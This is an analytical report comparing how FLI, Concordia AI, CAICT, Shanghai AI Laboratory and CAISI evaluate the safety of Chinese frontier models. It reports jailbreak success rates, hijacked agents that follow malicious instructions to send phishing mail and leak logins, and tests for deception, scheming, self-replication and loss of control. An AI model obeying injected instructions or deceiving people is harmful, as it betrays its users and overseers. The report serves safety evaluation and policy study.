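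Officials have diplomatic reasons to voice such concerns, and both September statements came shortly before Xi's summit with Donald Trump. Some of the concern is also about foreign models. China's state security minister named Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as possible threats to Chinese infrastructure. That doesn't mean he wants Alibaba to test Qwen for the same abilities. But TC260 had been writing about loss of control since 2024, well before the summit, and its guidance applies to Chinese developers, so it is hard to call these risks a Western preoccupation. The officials' statements do not settle whether companies should publish their test results or submit them privately.

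Yi Zeng's place on FLI's panel is only limited evidence against the charge that the criteria are Western-centric. He is one of seven reviewers, FLI keeps his grades secret, and not every reviewer grades every domain. If all seven had graded every domain, he would have had to score DeepSeek about 1.6 points higher in each one to raise it from an F to a D-minus. He also may not share the views of Chinese companies. According to Triolo, Zeng's group in Beijing studies catastrophic and existential risks, so he could agree with Western reviewers about what matters while DeepSeek's managers disagree with them all. His presence does help answer the narrower complaint that nobody on the panel understood Chinese regulation.

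In its recommendations, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) calls it "complete passivity" for a company to defer completely to government guidance as its strategy for controlling highly advanced AI. A defender of the Chinese companies could call this inconsistent. FLI praised Z.ai in December 2025 for being willing to defer to outside authorities in an emergency, and it wrote in the conclusion to its July 2026 index that the credibility of frontier AI safety could no longer rest on self-governance. If companies should not govern themselves, it seems odd to fault them for deferring to the government.

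The two positions are compatible as long as the government has given the company something to follow. A company can sensibly rely on the regulator for content labelling, because the regulator has told it what to label and how. But no binding national rule covers pre-release tests for biological weapons risks, so a company can't rely on one for those. TC260's guidance calls for developers to do their own testing, so even a company that followed it would have to run tests itself. The criticism is less fair to Z.ai than to the others, because Z.ai told FLI that it has an unpublished plan for controlling human-level AI.

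### Information control and compliance

Some critics are more worried that Western graders might give Chinese rules too much credit than that they ignore them. The rules often treat political control as "safety". The emergency response guide puts a serious violation of "core socialist values" in the same reporting category as a large data leak. The company must report such an incident immediately if it happens five times within 24 hours, affects more than 10,000 users or could harm society. Mondaq found that penalties across the country were mainly for content and missing registrations. For example, Shanghai's regulator summoned the makers of a chatbot app because its virtual characters had produced vulgar content.

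According to OhmyNews, the new framework also combines threats to ideological security and "cognitive warfare" with the dangers that American lawmakers discuss. TC260 counts foreign export controls as a safety risk too, because they can cut off supplies of chips and software. A company could work hard on this whole agenda and still do little about biological weapons or loss of control.

Alvin Wang Graylin's contribution to the report from Shanghai supports this criticism. People close to China's regulators told Graylin that "safety" in practice meant security and information control, and they paid comparatively little attention to chemical, biological and nuclear misuse. He also found that leading Chinese developers generally treat safety as a matter of compliance rather than a research priority of their own, and that they already find the existing rules burdensome.

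If Graylin is right, the charge of Western bias is much weaker. Developers that do what the rules require and little else will do little about risks that no binding rule covers, so low grades for Risk Assessment would reflect their practice. But he relied on conversations with people whose names and companies he doesn't give. A few weeks after the conference, Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights, which is one exception to the pattern he describes unless a regulator asked for the delay.

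Several of the people he spoke to blamed American chip restrictions for leaving developers with too little computing power for safety testing. This is plausible for tests that need a lot of computing power, but they had an interest in getting the restrictions lifted. A shortage of chips doesn't explain why a company would leave out the results of tests it had already run.

Triolo's account of the same conference is more hopeful. He says Shanghai AI Laboratory now treats safety as an engineering problem throughout a model's development, and no longer mainly as content moderation. The two accounts are compatible, because Triolo describes research institutes while Graylin describes companies and regulators. Triolo found little public evidence that the laboratory can demand access to models from Alibaba, DeepSeek or Z.ai before release, or that its findings affect regulators' decisions. China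 can therefore have serious frontier safety research while its companies concentrate on compliance.

DeepSeek has since gone beyond what the binding rules require, at least on paper. In December 2026 it published a summary of a policy on "systemic risks", a term it uses interchangeably with frontier risks, according to ITHome's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件*. The policy ties the release of a model to its capabilities:

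| Level | Model's capabilities | Conditions for release |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | DeepSeek may offer the model as a service and publish the weights |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the global frontier | An analysis of red lines, strict mitigations and explicit approval; before publishing the weights, also tests without safeguards and consideration of a staged release |
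| L3 | At or above the global frontier | An analysis of red lines; no publication of the weights unless DeepSeek can show and record a sufficient safety margin |

DeepSeek had not signed the Seoul commitments as of November 2025, but it has now published conditions under which it would withhold a model's weights. This undercuts the idea that a published framework is foreign to Chinese companies. The promise to test without safeguards also suits open-weight models, because their users can remove the safeguards.

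The policy's lowest level has a weakness. DeepSeek compares a new model with other companies' models, and ITHome mentions no further tests for a model weaker than the best open one. DeepSeek presumably reasons that such a model adds little danger when a stronger one is already available. But if the company that released the stronger model did no testing, DeepSeek could follow its own policy and release a dangerous model without testing it either.

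DeepSeek may also have written the policy partly for readers abroad. "Systemic risk" is the term in the EU's code of practice, and European customers or regulators may have wanted such a document. If so, the claim that public frameworks are a Western norm would be partly true, but the policy would also show that a Chinese company can adopt one while remaining subject to Chinese law. FLI's July grade for Safety Frameworks predates the policy, so DeepSeek's F no longer reflects what it has published.

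## Comparing Concordia AI's assessments

A published policy like DeepSeek's describes what a company intends to do but doesn't show how its models behave. Concordia AI, working from inside China, has studied both. Its report series, *The State of AI Safety in China*, describes research, regulation and company commitments, and its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform runs the same tests on Chinese and Western models.

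### Partners in China and abroad

Concordia works from Beijing and Singapore, according to the broadcaster Channel NewsAsia. It calls itself independent, but it works closely with organisations it writes about. It wrote a risk management framework with the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory, and in November 2026 it and Z.ai published one for open-weight models. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026) lists five contributors from Concordia and three from Z.ai.

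Concordia AI also takes part in official events. It hosted a safety forum at the 2025 World AI Conference in Shanghai, which Premier Li Qiang opened, and launched the second version of its monitoring platform at the 2026 conference.

Its Western connections are just as close. Tse handed out the first report in the series at the British government's AI safety summit in 2023. Concordia then briefed more than a dozen organisations on it, including Google DeepMind, whose models it now monitors, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of advanced AI. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

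An organisation in this position has reasons not to embarrass its partners. If that affects its work, it will probably show in what Concordia leaves out, since anyone with access to the models can rerun public benchmarks and catch a false score. In the platform's first results, the two model families with consistently low risk were both American, which is an unlikely result for an evaluator that favours its Chinese partners. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* also prominently featured a state-affiliated think tank's finding that most coding models lacked sufficient safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks.

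Concordia's relationship with Z.ai deserves more caution. Since November 2026, Concordia has been scoring the models of a company whose staff helped it write a risk framework. Outsiders could check the GLM scores by downloading the weights, but they have no way to tell whether Concordia softened or withheld a criticism of Z.ai's management.

### What the reports say about companies

The first edition of Concordia AI's series, in October 2023, examined how Chinese labs handled safety when developing large models. The update, *2024 in Review* (2025), dropped that question because of "limited transparency about AI companies' internal safety practices" and looked instead at public commitments, the work of industry associations and executives' statements.

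This is evidence against the view that Western graders have simply overlooked Chinese documents. Concordia's staff read Chinese and follow the industry professionally. If the companies had published much in Chinese about their internal safety work, Concordia should have found it and would have had good reason to report it. Its judgement dates from January 2025, before DeepSeek published its safety evaluation of R1, so it is only weak evidence about later disclosures.

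The review describes companies without grading them. However, Concordia called independent safety ratings "valuable metrics for evaluating corporate safety practices" and expected Chinese companies to receive them as they expanded abroad.

Some of the evidence in the review is weak. Concordia reports that the chief executives of four Chinese start-ups discussed AI safety at a Beijing conference in June 2024. The head of Baichuan compared human-level AI to nuclear bombs in its potential to cause extinction, and the head of Moonshot mentioned the possibility of a model "possessing its own intentions". Zhipu's chief executive cited the Seoul commitments, which his company had signed the month before. These remarks show that the executives knew about frontier risks, but such remarks are easy to make. Concordia noted that it was unclear how companies would carry out their pledges and that the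 December 2024 commitments had no timeline.

The review has firmer evidence on regulation. Companies registered 238 generative AI services in 2024, bringing the total to 302. Before launching a service, a developer must test the model against a bank of questions, give regulators access to it, and get approval from both provincial and national authorities. Z.ai told FLI that it had commissioned no outside testing of GLM-5 before release. A regulator could still have examined a service built on the model, since a company does not commission a compulsory check. However, the test questions mostly concern prohibited content, discrimination and commercial violations, not frontier risks.

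Concordia also collects Chinese papers on the safety of frontier models and looks at each paper's last two or three authors, who usually lead the research. It lists a group as key if at least one of the group's researchers has been among these last authors on three or more papers.

| | May 2024 | December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier safety papers per month | Nearly 15 (previous six months) | 18 (average for the year) |
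| Key research groups | 11 | 24 |
| Company labs among them | 2 | 5 |

The number of groups more than doubled, but company labs still made up only about a fifth of them. The two company labs in May 2024 were ByteDance's Responsible AI team and Microsoft Research Asia, the Beijing-based arm of an American company. ByteDance's safety researchers worked in the United States. None of the three Chinese companies that FLI now grades had a research group on the list then.

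A paper count is a poor measure of how carefully a company tests its products. Researchers can publish on safety while the product team ignores them, and a company can test every model without writing papers. The count does suggest that much of China's published work on frontier safety in 2024 came from universities, so the growth of Chinese safety research is not evidence about safety practice at DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba.

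An evaluator of published safety frameworks might also miss companies' work on standards. In April 2024 the World Digital Technology Academy, an international body, released two standards for testing the security of generative AI. Ant Group employees wrote most of the one on language models. Baidu, iFlytek and Tencent also took part in the project, as did OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The standard for generative AI applications includes five tests for "excessive agency", meaning that a system does more than its users intended. Their participation shows that some Chinese companies had relevant expertise and were willing to work with American competitors on testing, but not that they applied the tests to their own models.

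Concordia AI released the 2026 edition of the series, with an interactive companion website, on 14 July, about a week after FLI published its latest grades.

### How the platform calculates risk

Concordia set up the platform because developers' own assessments are not standardised and outsiders rarely verify them, while one-off third-party tests do not track changes over time. The platform repeats the same procedure for each model in each of its four risk areas.

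1. Concordia runs the model on capability benchmarks, which measure whether it knows or can do things that would be useful for causing harm. The results give a Capability Score.
2. It runs the model on safety benchmarks, which measure whether the model refuses harmful requests, resists attempts to get around its safeguards and answers honestly. These give a Safety Score, where higher is safer.
3. It combines the two scores into a Risk Index, which is high when a model is capable and poorly safeguarded.
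4. It compares the index across successive models and records the highest value that any model has reached so far.

The benchmarks include the following:

| Benchmark | What it measures | Score it affects |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Cyber and WMDP-Chem | Knowledge relevant to cyberattacks and chemical weapons | Capability |
| CyberSecEval 2 | Exploiting software vulnerabilities | Capability |
| CyBench | Solving hacking exercises | Capability |
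| BioLP-Bench | Troubleshooting laboratory protocols in biology | Capability |
| LAB-Bench | Planning cloning experiments and understanding DNA and protein sequences | Capability |
| SciKnowEval and SOSBench | Refusing harmful scientific requests | Safety |
| StrongReject | Resisting 31 jailbreak methods | Safety |
| MASK | Honesty | Safety |

GPT-5 can serve as an example. At its high reasoning setting, it scored 71.5 on the LAB-Bench questions about DNA and protein sequences, close to the human expert level of 79. The GPT family consistently scored above 80 on StrongReject. The simplest way to combine two such scores is to multiply the capability by the share of safety that is missing:

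71.5 × (1 − 0.80) = 14.3.

A model with the same capability and a safety score of 60 would get 28.6, which is twice as high. This calculation only illustrates the principle, because Concordia uses several benchmarks in each area. 14.3 is not its published index for GPT-5.

The example also shows that a low index can result from low capability as well as from strong safety. A much weaker model with a capability score of 30 and a safety score of 50 would get 15, almost the same as GPT-5, even though its developer may have done very little to make it safe. The index is a reasonable guide to how much danger a model poses, but readers judging the developer's work should look at the safety score separately.

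An increase in capability also raises the index unless safety improves enough to offset it. If a company's next model improves from 50 to 70 on capability while its safety score stays at 60, the risk in the simplified calculation rises from 20 to 28. To keep the risk at 20, the company would have to raise the safety score to about 71. Concordia found that reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer, were far more capable than other models but about equally safe. As a result, they made up most of the models with the worst combinations of capability and safety.

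Concordia's choice of benchmarks is relevant to the charge that Western criteria don't fit Chinese developers. Several of the benchmarks are American, including Meta's CyberSecEval and CyBench, which researchers at Stanford created. Concordia is based in Beijing and evidently considers these tests suitable for Chinese models. But using them makes Concordia only a partly independent check on Western evaluators, because a flaw in a shared benchmark would affect both.

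### Results from 2025 and 2026

Concordia's first edition covered the third quarter of 2025 and models from 15 developers. The highest Risk Index had risen in every area over the previous year, by 31% in cyber offence, 38% in biological risks, 17% in chemical risks and 50% in loss of control.

Model families followed different paths:

| Model family | Developer | Change in risk over the year |
|---|---|---|
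| Claude | Anthropic | Low and stable in all four areas |
| GPT | OpenAI | Low and stable in all four areas |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek | Early spike, then a decline in cyber, biological and chemical risks |
| Qwen | Alibaba | Same as DeepSeek |
| MiniMax | MiniMax | Same as DeepSeek |
| Hunyuan | Tencent | Steep rise in biological risks |
| Grok | xAI | Sharp rise in loss-of-control risk |

Claude and GPT were among the most capable models, so their low risk scores must come from strong safeguards. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for instance, was one of two models that outperformed human experts on the cloning problems in LAB-Bench. A model that good at biology can only have a low biological Risk Index if it reliably refuses harmful requests.

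The decline at DeepSeek, Alibaba and MiniMax is more useful for judging their practice. New models are usually more capable than the ones they replace, so a falling index most likely means that the later models had better safeguards. The companies may have worked on these safeguards even if they published little about them. A less flattering explanation is that training the models to refuse content that Chinese regulators prohibit also made them refuse more requests about weapons. Another is that the developers trained them on questions similar to those in the benchmarks.

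Most models still had weak safeguards:

| Test | Models with good results | Models with poor results |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful biology requests (SciKnowEval) | 40% refused more than 80% of requests | 35% refused fewer than half |
| Harmful biology requests (SOSBench) | 15% refused more than 80% | 35% refused fewer than 20% |
| Harmful chemistry requests (SOSBench) | 30% refused more than 80% | 25% refused fewer than 40% |
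| Jailbreaks (StrongReject) | 40% scored above 80 | 20% scored below 60 |
| Honesty (MASK) | Four models scored above 80 | 30% scored below 50 |

In the same group of models, 40% did well on one of the two biology tests and only 15% did well on the other. A company's claim that its model "refuses most biological weapons requests" therefore means little unless the company names the test.

Open-weight models did about as well as closed ones overall but were notably less safe on biology. This weakens the idea that open release explains the poor record of Chinese developers, since a developer can train a model to refuse harmful requests before releasing its weights. But a refusal test on the released version cannot show how the model behaves after someone removes its safeguards.

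Concordia AI reported on 29 May that by the first quarter of 2026 safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. The progress on misuse was a change from 2025, when refusal rates for harmful chemistry requests had hardly risen in a year. Developers can reduce misuse by training a model to recognise and refuse certain requests. Deception is harder to fix because it can arise during an ordinary task, when there is no harmful request to refuse. Chinese rules may also contribute to the difference, as they require developers to test refusals but not honesty.

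The second version of the platform came out on 19 July 2026. In its 12 August update, Concordia AI announced that risk indices had risen "severalfold" and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold. These numbers probably don't measure the same thing as the increases of 17% to 50% in the first edition, although they sound far more alarming.

In 2025, the best scores on the cyber benchmarks were already 88.0 on WMDP-Cyber, 91.7 on CyberSecEval 2 and 40.0 on CyBench. Each has a maximum of 100, so their average could rise by at most 37%, from 73.2 to 100. Higher scores on these tests alone could not multiply the cyber risk of the most capable models several times over. Their safeguards would also have to have become much worse, but Concordia had reported in May that safeguards against misuse were improving. A less capable model's scores could have risen further, but harder benchmarks or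 a new scale in version 2.0 seem likely to explain much of the jump.

A reader should therefore compare scores within version 2.0 and not add the new increase to the old percentages. Nobody has to act when a model crosses the threshold, unlike one in a company's safety framework.

### Agreement with the Western grades

Claude had consistently low risk on Concordia's platform, and Anthropic has the highest overall grade in the Future of Life Institute (FLI)'s *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). Both evaluators also found problems at xAI, which failed FLI's index and whose Grok models showed a sharp rise in loss-of-control risk on Concordia's platform. The agreement on Anthropic is useful because FLI's reviewers mostly read documents, while Concordia tested models.

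The comparison is harder for Chinese companies. FLI's July 2026 grades cover newer models than Concordia's first edition, so FLI's December 2025 grades, a D for DeepSeek and a D-minus for Alibaba Cloud, are a better match. Concordia's results for the same period fit low grades, since only the Claude and GPT families had consistently strong protection against jailbreaks. But FLI's overall grades don't reflect that DeepSeek's and Alibaba's models had become less risky during the year, because model behaviour affects only one of FLI's six domains.

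Concordia's summary of the first edition doesn't describe a trend for Z.ai's GLM models. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) fills part of this gap with separate model tests from September 2026. It grades models from the same nine companies that FLI assesses, using benchmarks relevant to the European Union's code of practice.

| Company | Systemic risk overall | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks |
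|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B+ | A- |
| OpenAI | B | A- |
| xAI | C+ | B- |
| Z.ai | C+ | B- |
| Google | C | B- |
| Alibaba | C | C+ |
| Meta | D+ | D+ |
| DeepSeek | D | D |
| Mistral | F+ | F |

The dashboard and FLI grade different things, so their letter grades are not comparable, but the order of the companies is informative. FLI ranks Google DeepMind and Meta above all three Chinese companies. The dashboard ranks Z.ai above both, and Alibaba level with Google and above Meta. On HarmBench, which asks directly for help with chemical or biological harm, Z.ai scored 30.3, Google 24.6, Alibaba 21.4 and Meta 15.7. Anthropic scored much higher, at 77.0.

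FLI's own evidence supports this. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got their best July grade, a C-minus, in Current Harms, the domain with the model benchmarks. Their low overall grades come mainly from the domains on testing, planning and governance. A customer would be wrong to read a D-minus as a warning that Qwen or GLM behaves much worse than Google's or Meta's models.

DeepSeek does no better on the model tests. Its D in the dashboard puts it eighth of nine, the same place as in FLI's index, and it scored only 8.0 on HarmBench. FLI also lowered DeepSeek's grade for Current Harms from a D-plus to a D-minus when V4 replaced R1, so the improvement that Concordia saw in 2025 may not have lasted. DeepSeek may well do safety work that it doesn't publish, but any such work has not given its models strong safeguards.

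xAI is a useful warning against reading too much into a good model score. It has an F from FLI and the same C+ as Z.ai in the dashboard. If a decent score were enough to show that a grade was unfair to a Chinese company, it would have to excuse xAI as well.

### Governance that a score leaves out

A model's score cannot show how the company would have acted on a bad result. For example, a benchmark can measure the version of GLM-5.3 that Z.ai released after a two-week delay, but it cannot show who at the company had the authority to delay the release further.

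Scores can also stay the same while a company's policies get worse. FLI's main recommendation to Anthropic in July 2026 was to reverse its retreat from earlier commitments to pause development. The retreat did not change Claude's answers on a refusal test, but it could matter a great deal for a future model, which no benchmark can test yet.

Testing a finished model also does not reveal incidents that happened inside the company. Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, writes in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* that many Chinese labs withhold details of their internal safety tests and have no whistleblower policies. Colville searched the labs' technical papers for incidents and found agents that used network access their test environments already allowed, and some that crashed internal infrastructure. None of the papers reports an agent breaking out of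 a properly secured environment or causing an incident in someone else's systems. There may have been no such incidents, but Chinese rules require companies to report serious incidents only to the authorities, so the public might never hear about one.

Sometimes a company does not fully control what it discloses. Z.ai kept a public list of vulnerabilities that GLM-5.3 had found, all of which the company said were already public. It later took the list down and said that future findings would appear in state vulnerability databases. Colville links the change to Beijing's rules on disclosing such flaws. The removal would not affect GLM-5.3's benchmark scores, but FLI's reviewers could reasonably see it as a loss of transparency, even though the rules may have left Z.ai little choice.

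## Comparing government-backed tests in China and the United States

Three state-backed bodies test Chinese models: CAICT and Shanghai AI Laboratory in China, and CAISI in the United States. CAICT and CAISI have reasons to want a particular result, because CAICT organises the companies whose models it tests, and CAISI is the American AI industry's main contact in government and has a mandate to keep the United States ahead. If both sides find the same weakness in a Chinese model, bias on either side is a poor explanation for it.

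### CAICT's benchmark and its test of coding models

CAICT launched its AI Safety Benchmark in April 2024. The first edition was broad, covering even a model's "appeal for power" and "inclination for anti-humanity", according to *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*, an issue of political scientist Jeff Ding's ChinAI newsletter. The published results then narrowed, and CAICT's update for the first quarter of 2025 covered only hallucination, in which a model presents false statements as fact. All 15 models in that update hallucinated more than 10% of the time.

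In July 2025 CAICT carried out a test with more bearing on frontier risks. It examined 15 open-source coding models: two from DeepSeek, nine from Alibaba's Qwen family and four from Zhipu's GLM family, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. CAICT published the full results that November. Concordia AI summarises them by type of task:

| Task | What the model does | Result |
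|---|---|---|
| Text to code | Writes a program from a description | Non-experts got working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, and 9.5% of outputs could do real harm without any changes |
| Code to code | Rewrites existing code | The models resisted malicious rewriting 53.7% of the time |
| Code to text | Explains what code does | Some errors, but less potential for misuse |

When the testers used more advanced attacks on the models' safeguards, the models refused less than 40% of the time. CAICT rated one model's risk as controllable, three as low, nine as medium and two as high. It tested for both misuse and malfunctions, such as faulty or invented code, so a poor rating may partly reflect unreliable coding.

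CAICT did not say which model got which rating, but only four of the 15 models did better than medium risk, so at least five of Alibaba's nine Qwen models must have been rated medium or high risk. The totals don't support a similar conclusion about the other two companies. All four GLM models could be the four that did better, and DeepSeek's two models could be the two high-risk ones or could both be low-risk.

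CAICT, a Chinese state-backed tester, considers help with cyberattacks a safety problem and found it in models from at least one of the three companies that FLI grades. CAICT tested only Chinese models, so its results can't show whether American coding models would have done better.

CAICT has also tested for risks that a Western grader would hardly count as safety risks. CAICT and Ant Group examined DeepSeek's R1 and found that 6% of its reasoning processes touched on sensitive categories, which they called a "new type of content security risk". CAICT also reported that one Chinese reasoning model's rate of harmful output rose by 200% under attack. It did not name the model and, according to ChinAI, did not publish the starting rate, so the rise could be from 1% to 3% or from 20% to 60%.

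CAICT released version 2.0 of its benchmark on 10 February 2026, according to Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China*. The earlier version covered content safety, resistance to attacks and the safety of applications. The new one adds AI agents, the use of AI in sectors such as energy and finance, and frontier safety. CAICT's definition of frontier safety includes deception, self-awareness, loss of control and misuse in dangerous domains.

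CAICT's first results for 2026 covered agents that run on devices such as phones. The agents rarely produced harmful content, but many did not reliably refuse unsafe or malicious tasks. The tests CAICT announced for the first half of the year covered only part of version 2.0 of the benchmark, and Concordia AI could not tell when CAICT would test for the full range of frontier risks.

The 2026 tests also depend on companies choosing to take part. CAICT invited them to register models for assessment and said it would issue certificates and publicise the results, but a company that expects a bad result can stay away. The test of open-source coding models may have been tougher in this respect, because anyone can obtain such a model without the developer's help.

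CAICT's priorities may explain the slow start on frontier risks. In its November 2025 report, it gave loss of control a "medium-low" priority because it considered the harm very severe but unlikely in the near term. The report did not cover biological or chemical weapons, which surprised Concordia AI because CAICT's president had publicly stressed those risks.

### Shanghai AI Laboratory's yellow and red lines

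Shanghai AI Laboratory has gone much further on frontier risks. It wrote the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework with Concordia AI. The framework sets red lines, which mark intolerable outcomes, and yellow lines, which give early warning based on concrete scenarios that could lead to those outcomes.

An assessor draws the lines by considering where people use a model, who might cause harm with it, and which of its abilities would help them. For instance, the ability to correct mistakes in laboratory procedures is more worrying in a public chatbot, which someone planning an attack could use, than in a tool restricted to vetted researchers.

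The framework also sets out a response to each result. A model below the yellow line is in the green zone and suitable for routine use with continuous monitoring. A model in the yellow zone needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release. If a model crosses a red line, its developer should suspend development, deployment or both until the risk is under control. The commitments Chinese companies made in December 2024 contain no such rule.

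In July 2025 the laboratory applied the framework to 18 models. Eight were Chinese (six from Alibaba and two from DeepSeek), and the others came from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) has results for seven areas:

| Area | Result |
|---|---|
| Cyber offence | All models in the green zone |
| Uncontrolled AI research and development | All models in the green zone |
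| Self-replication | Most in the green zone, some reasoning models in the yellow |
| Strategic deception and scheming | Most in the green zone, some reasoning models in the yellow |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Most in the yellow zone |
| Biological and chemical risks | The laboratory could not rule out the yellow zone for most models |
| Collusion between AI agents | No zone assigned |

No model crossed a red line, but the laboratory warned that newer models were getting gradually lower safety scores for cyber offence, persuasion and collusion. It also said that firmer conclusions about biology and chemistry would require a more detailed study of the threats.

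The laboratory later worked with two other Chinese institutions to build PACEbench, a test of models' ability to carry out cyberattacks on several linked computers with real defences. According to Concordia AI, the seven frontier models in the study managed some simple tasks, but none got past defences such as a web application firewall. The researchers concluded in late 2025 that models did not yet pose a significant threat in real cyberattacks, but models have improved since then.

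The laboratory's framework does not count as a safety framework for the Chinese companies, even though it covers their models and a Chinese state institution helped write it. The laboratory has no say in whether DeepSeek or Alibaba releases a model. Under the framework, a model that crosses a red line should be suspended, but only the developer can do that, and neither company has promised to. The laboratory also tested Claude and GPT models under the framework, which does not mean that Anthropic and OpenAI have adopted it.

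The tests also came too late to inform release decisions, because the laboratory tested models that were already available, including DeepSeek's R1-0528 and Alibaba's Qwen 3. When DeepSeek published its own policy in December 2026, it based the levels mainly on how a model compares with other companies' models, not on the laboratory's zones.

Companies could still use the laboratory's methods without adopting its framework, but they have published little evidence of doing so. The Indian Express reports in *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* that SemiAnalysis found no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published tests across cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks. The laboratory had tested other developers' models in all three areas more than a year earlier.

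The framework might reach companies through national standards. In March 2026 TC260 set up a working group on AI safety, chaired by the laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, with Wei Kai, a CAICT official, as one of the vice-chairs. At its first meeting Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance". TC260's published priorities for 2026 included agent safety and safety guardrails, but not thresholds for dangerous capabilities.

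### CAISI's evaluations of Chinese models

CAISI tests Chinese models under political direction. President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed it to study frontier models from China and publish its evaluations. The plan also asked it to look for security vulnerabilities and "malign foreign influence". When CAISI published its evaluation of DeepSeek that September, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described it as a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI" and said that "American AI dominates". He also called relying on foreign AI dangerous and short-sighted.

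The evaluation itself was more specific than Lutnick. CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks. Its main findings on security and political content were:

| Measure | DeepSeek | American comparison models |
|---|---|---|
| Overtly malicious requests answered when testers used a common jailbreak | 94% (R1-0528) | 8% |
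| Likelihood that an agent follows malicious instructions instead of its user's | 12 times as high (R1-0528) | Baseline |
| Inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives repeated | Four times as many | Baseline |

R1-0528 was the most secure of the three DeepSeek models on the first two measures. The hijacked agents sent phishing e-mails, ran malware and passed on users' login details, all in a simulated environment. CAISI also evaluated DeepSeek on performance and price, which are not safety measures. One of the American models (GPT-5-mini, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek*, 2025) cost 35% less than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance.

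CAISI has since published evaluations of four more Chinese models, but the evaluations differ too much in scope to serve as a series of comparable safety grades.

| Published | Model | What the testers examined | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking (Moonshot) | Capability and political censorship | Heavily censored in Chinese, much less so in other languages |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Capability and cost | About eight months behind the American frontier |
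| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | Capability, agent security, and safeguards in cyber and biology | Mixed |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 (Moonshot), with the British government's AI Security Institute | Cyber capability | Well behind the best American models, with safeguards that did not stop offensive cyber work |

CAISI reported that V4 was the most capable Chinese model it had tested, and cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks. The eight-month lag CAISI found concerns ability and is not evidence for or against the F that FLI gave DeepSeek two months later.

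CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) has the most detail on safeguards. CAISI sent the model 30 single requests for help with cyberattacks, each with a clearly malicious purpose. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even when the testers added publicly known jailbreaks. But it never refused when CAISI gave it ten longer tasks that required it to develop working exploits step by step, though those tasks didn't state a malicious purpose as openly.

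GLM-5.2's results were also mixed in other areas. It answered sensitive questions about biology less often than the other Chinese models, including DeepSeek V4, but still much more often than the American ones. CAISI measured whether the models answered and how much detail they gave, not whether the answers were correct. None of the publicly known hijacking attacks worked on GLM-5.2 when it acted as an agent. It also seemed to withstand attacks tailored to it for longer than other open-weight models did, though not for as long as the closed American ones.

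Several of these samples are small. With 30 requests, a single answer changes the refusal rate by more than three percentage points. A model that refuses a quarter of all exploit tasks would still have a chance of about 6% of refusing none out of ten:

0.75¹⁰ ≈ 0.056.

So CAISI's result is good evidence that GLM-5.2 rarely refuses such tasks, but it doesn't establish that the model never does.

The same model can get different scores on the same public benchmark in separate evaluations. CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4%, with a margin of 0.9 points, on ExploitBench, which tests how far a model can get in exploiting flaws in the software that runs code in the Chrome browser. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published about two weeks later, reported a score of 24% for GLM-5.2. Small differences between models' scores from separate evaluations therefore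 mean little.

Kimi K3's 32% is a clearer improvement on GLM-5.2. The testers also had K3 attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, so the result suggests a danger to small, poorly protected organisations. It is consistent with the PACEbench finding that earlier models failed against real defences.

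The two institutes published the assessment on 23 July, four days before Moonshot's planned deadline for releasing K3's weights. Prospective users could therefore read government test results before they could download the model, which is rare for a Chinese release and is to the credit of the testers rather than Moonshot.

The tone of CAISI's work has changed since Lutnick's remarks. Its later evaluations report some strengths of Chinese models, such as V4's low cost and GLM-5.2's resistance to hijacking. Because the agency has a mandate to promote American AI, these findings make its unfavourable results harder to dismiss as propaganda. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that the centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Its partnership with Scale has produced a set of 600 questions on chemistry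 with both peaceful and harmful uses, a subject missing from the main findings of its evaluations of Chinese models.

### How the design of a test affects the verdict

| | CAICT | Shanghai AI Laboratory | CAISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Chinese | Chinese, American and French | Chinese, with American models for comparison |
| Yardstick | Its own risk ratings | Yellow and red lines | The American models' results |
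| Frontier risks with published results | Misuse of coding models | Seven areas, including biology, deception and self-replication | Cyber ability, and refusals in cyber and biology |
| Political content | Compliance with Chinese law, policy and values | Not one of its seven areas | Agreement with Communist Party narratives |
| Publication | Anonymous results | Named models | Named models |

Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAISI both tested DeepSeek's R1-0528 in 2025, and their results show how much a safety assessment depends on the criteria used. The laboratory put the model in the green zone for cyber offence, which under its rules means the risk is manageable. CAISI found that the model answered 94% of malicious requests under a common jailbreak, and the Commerce Secretary warned Americans about relying on such models.

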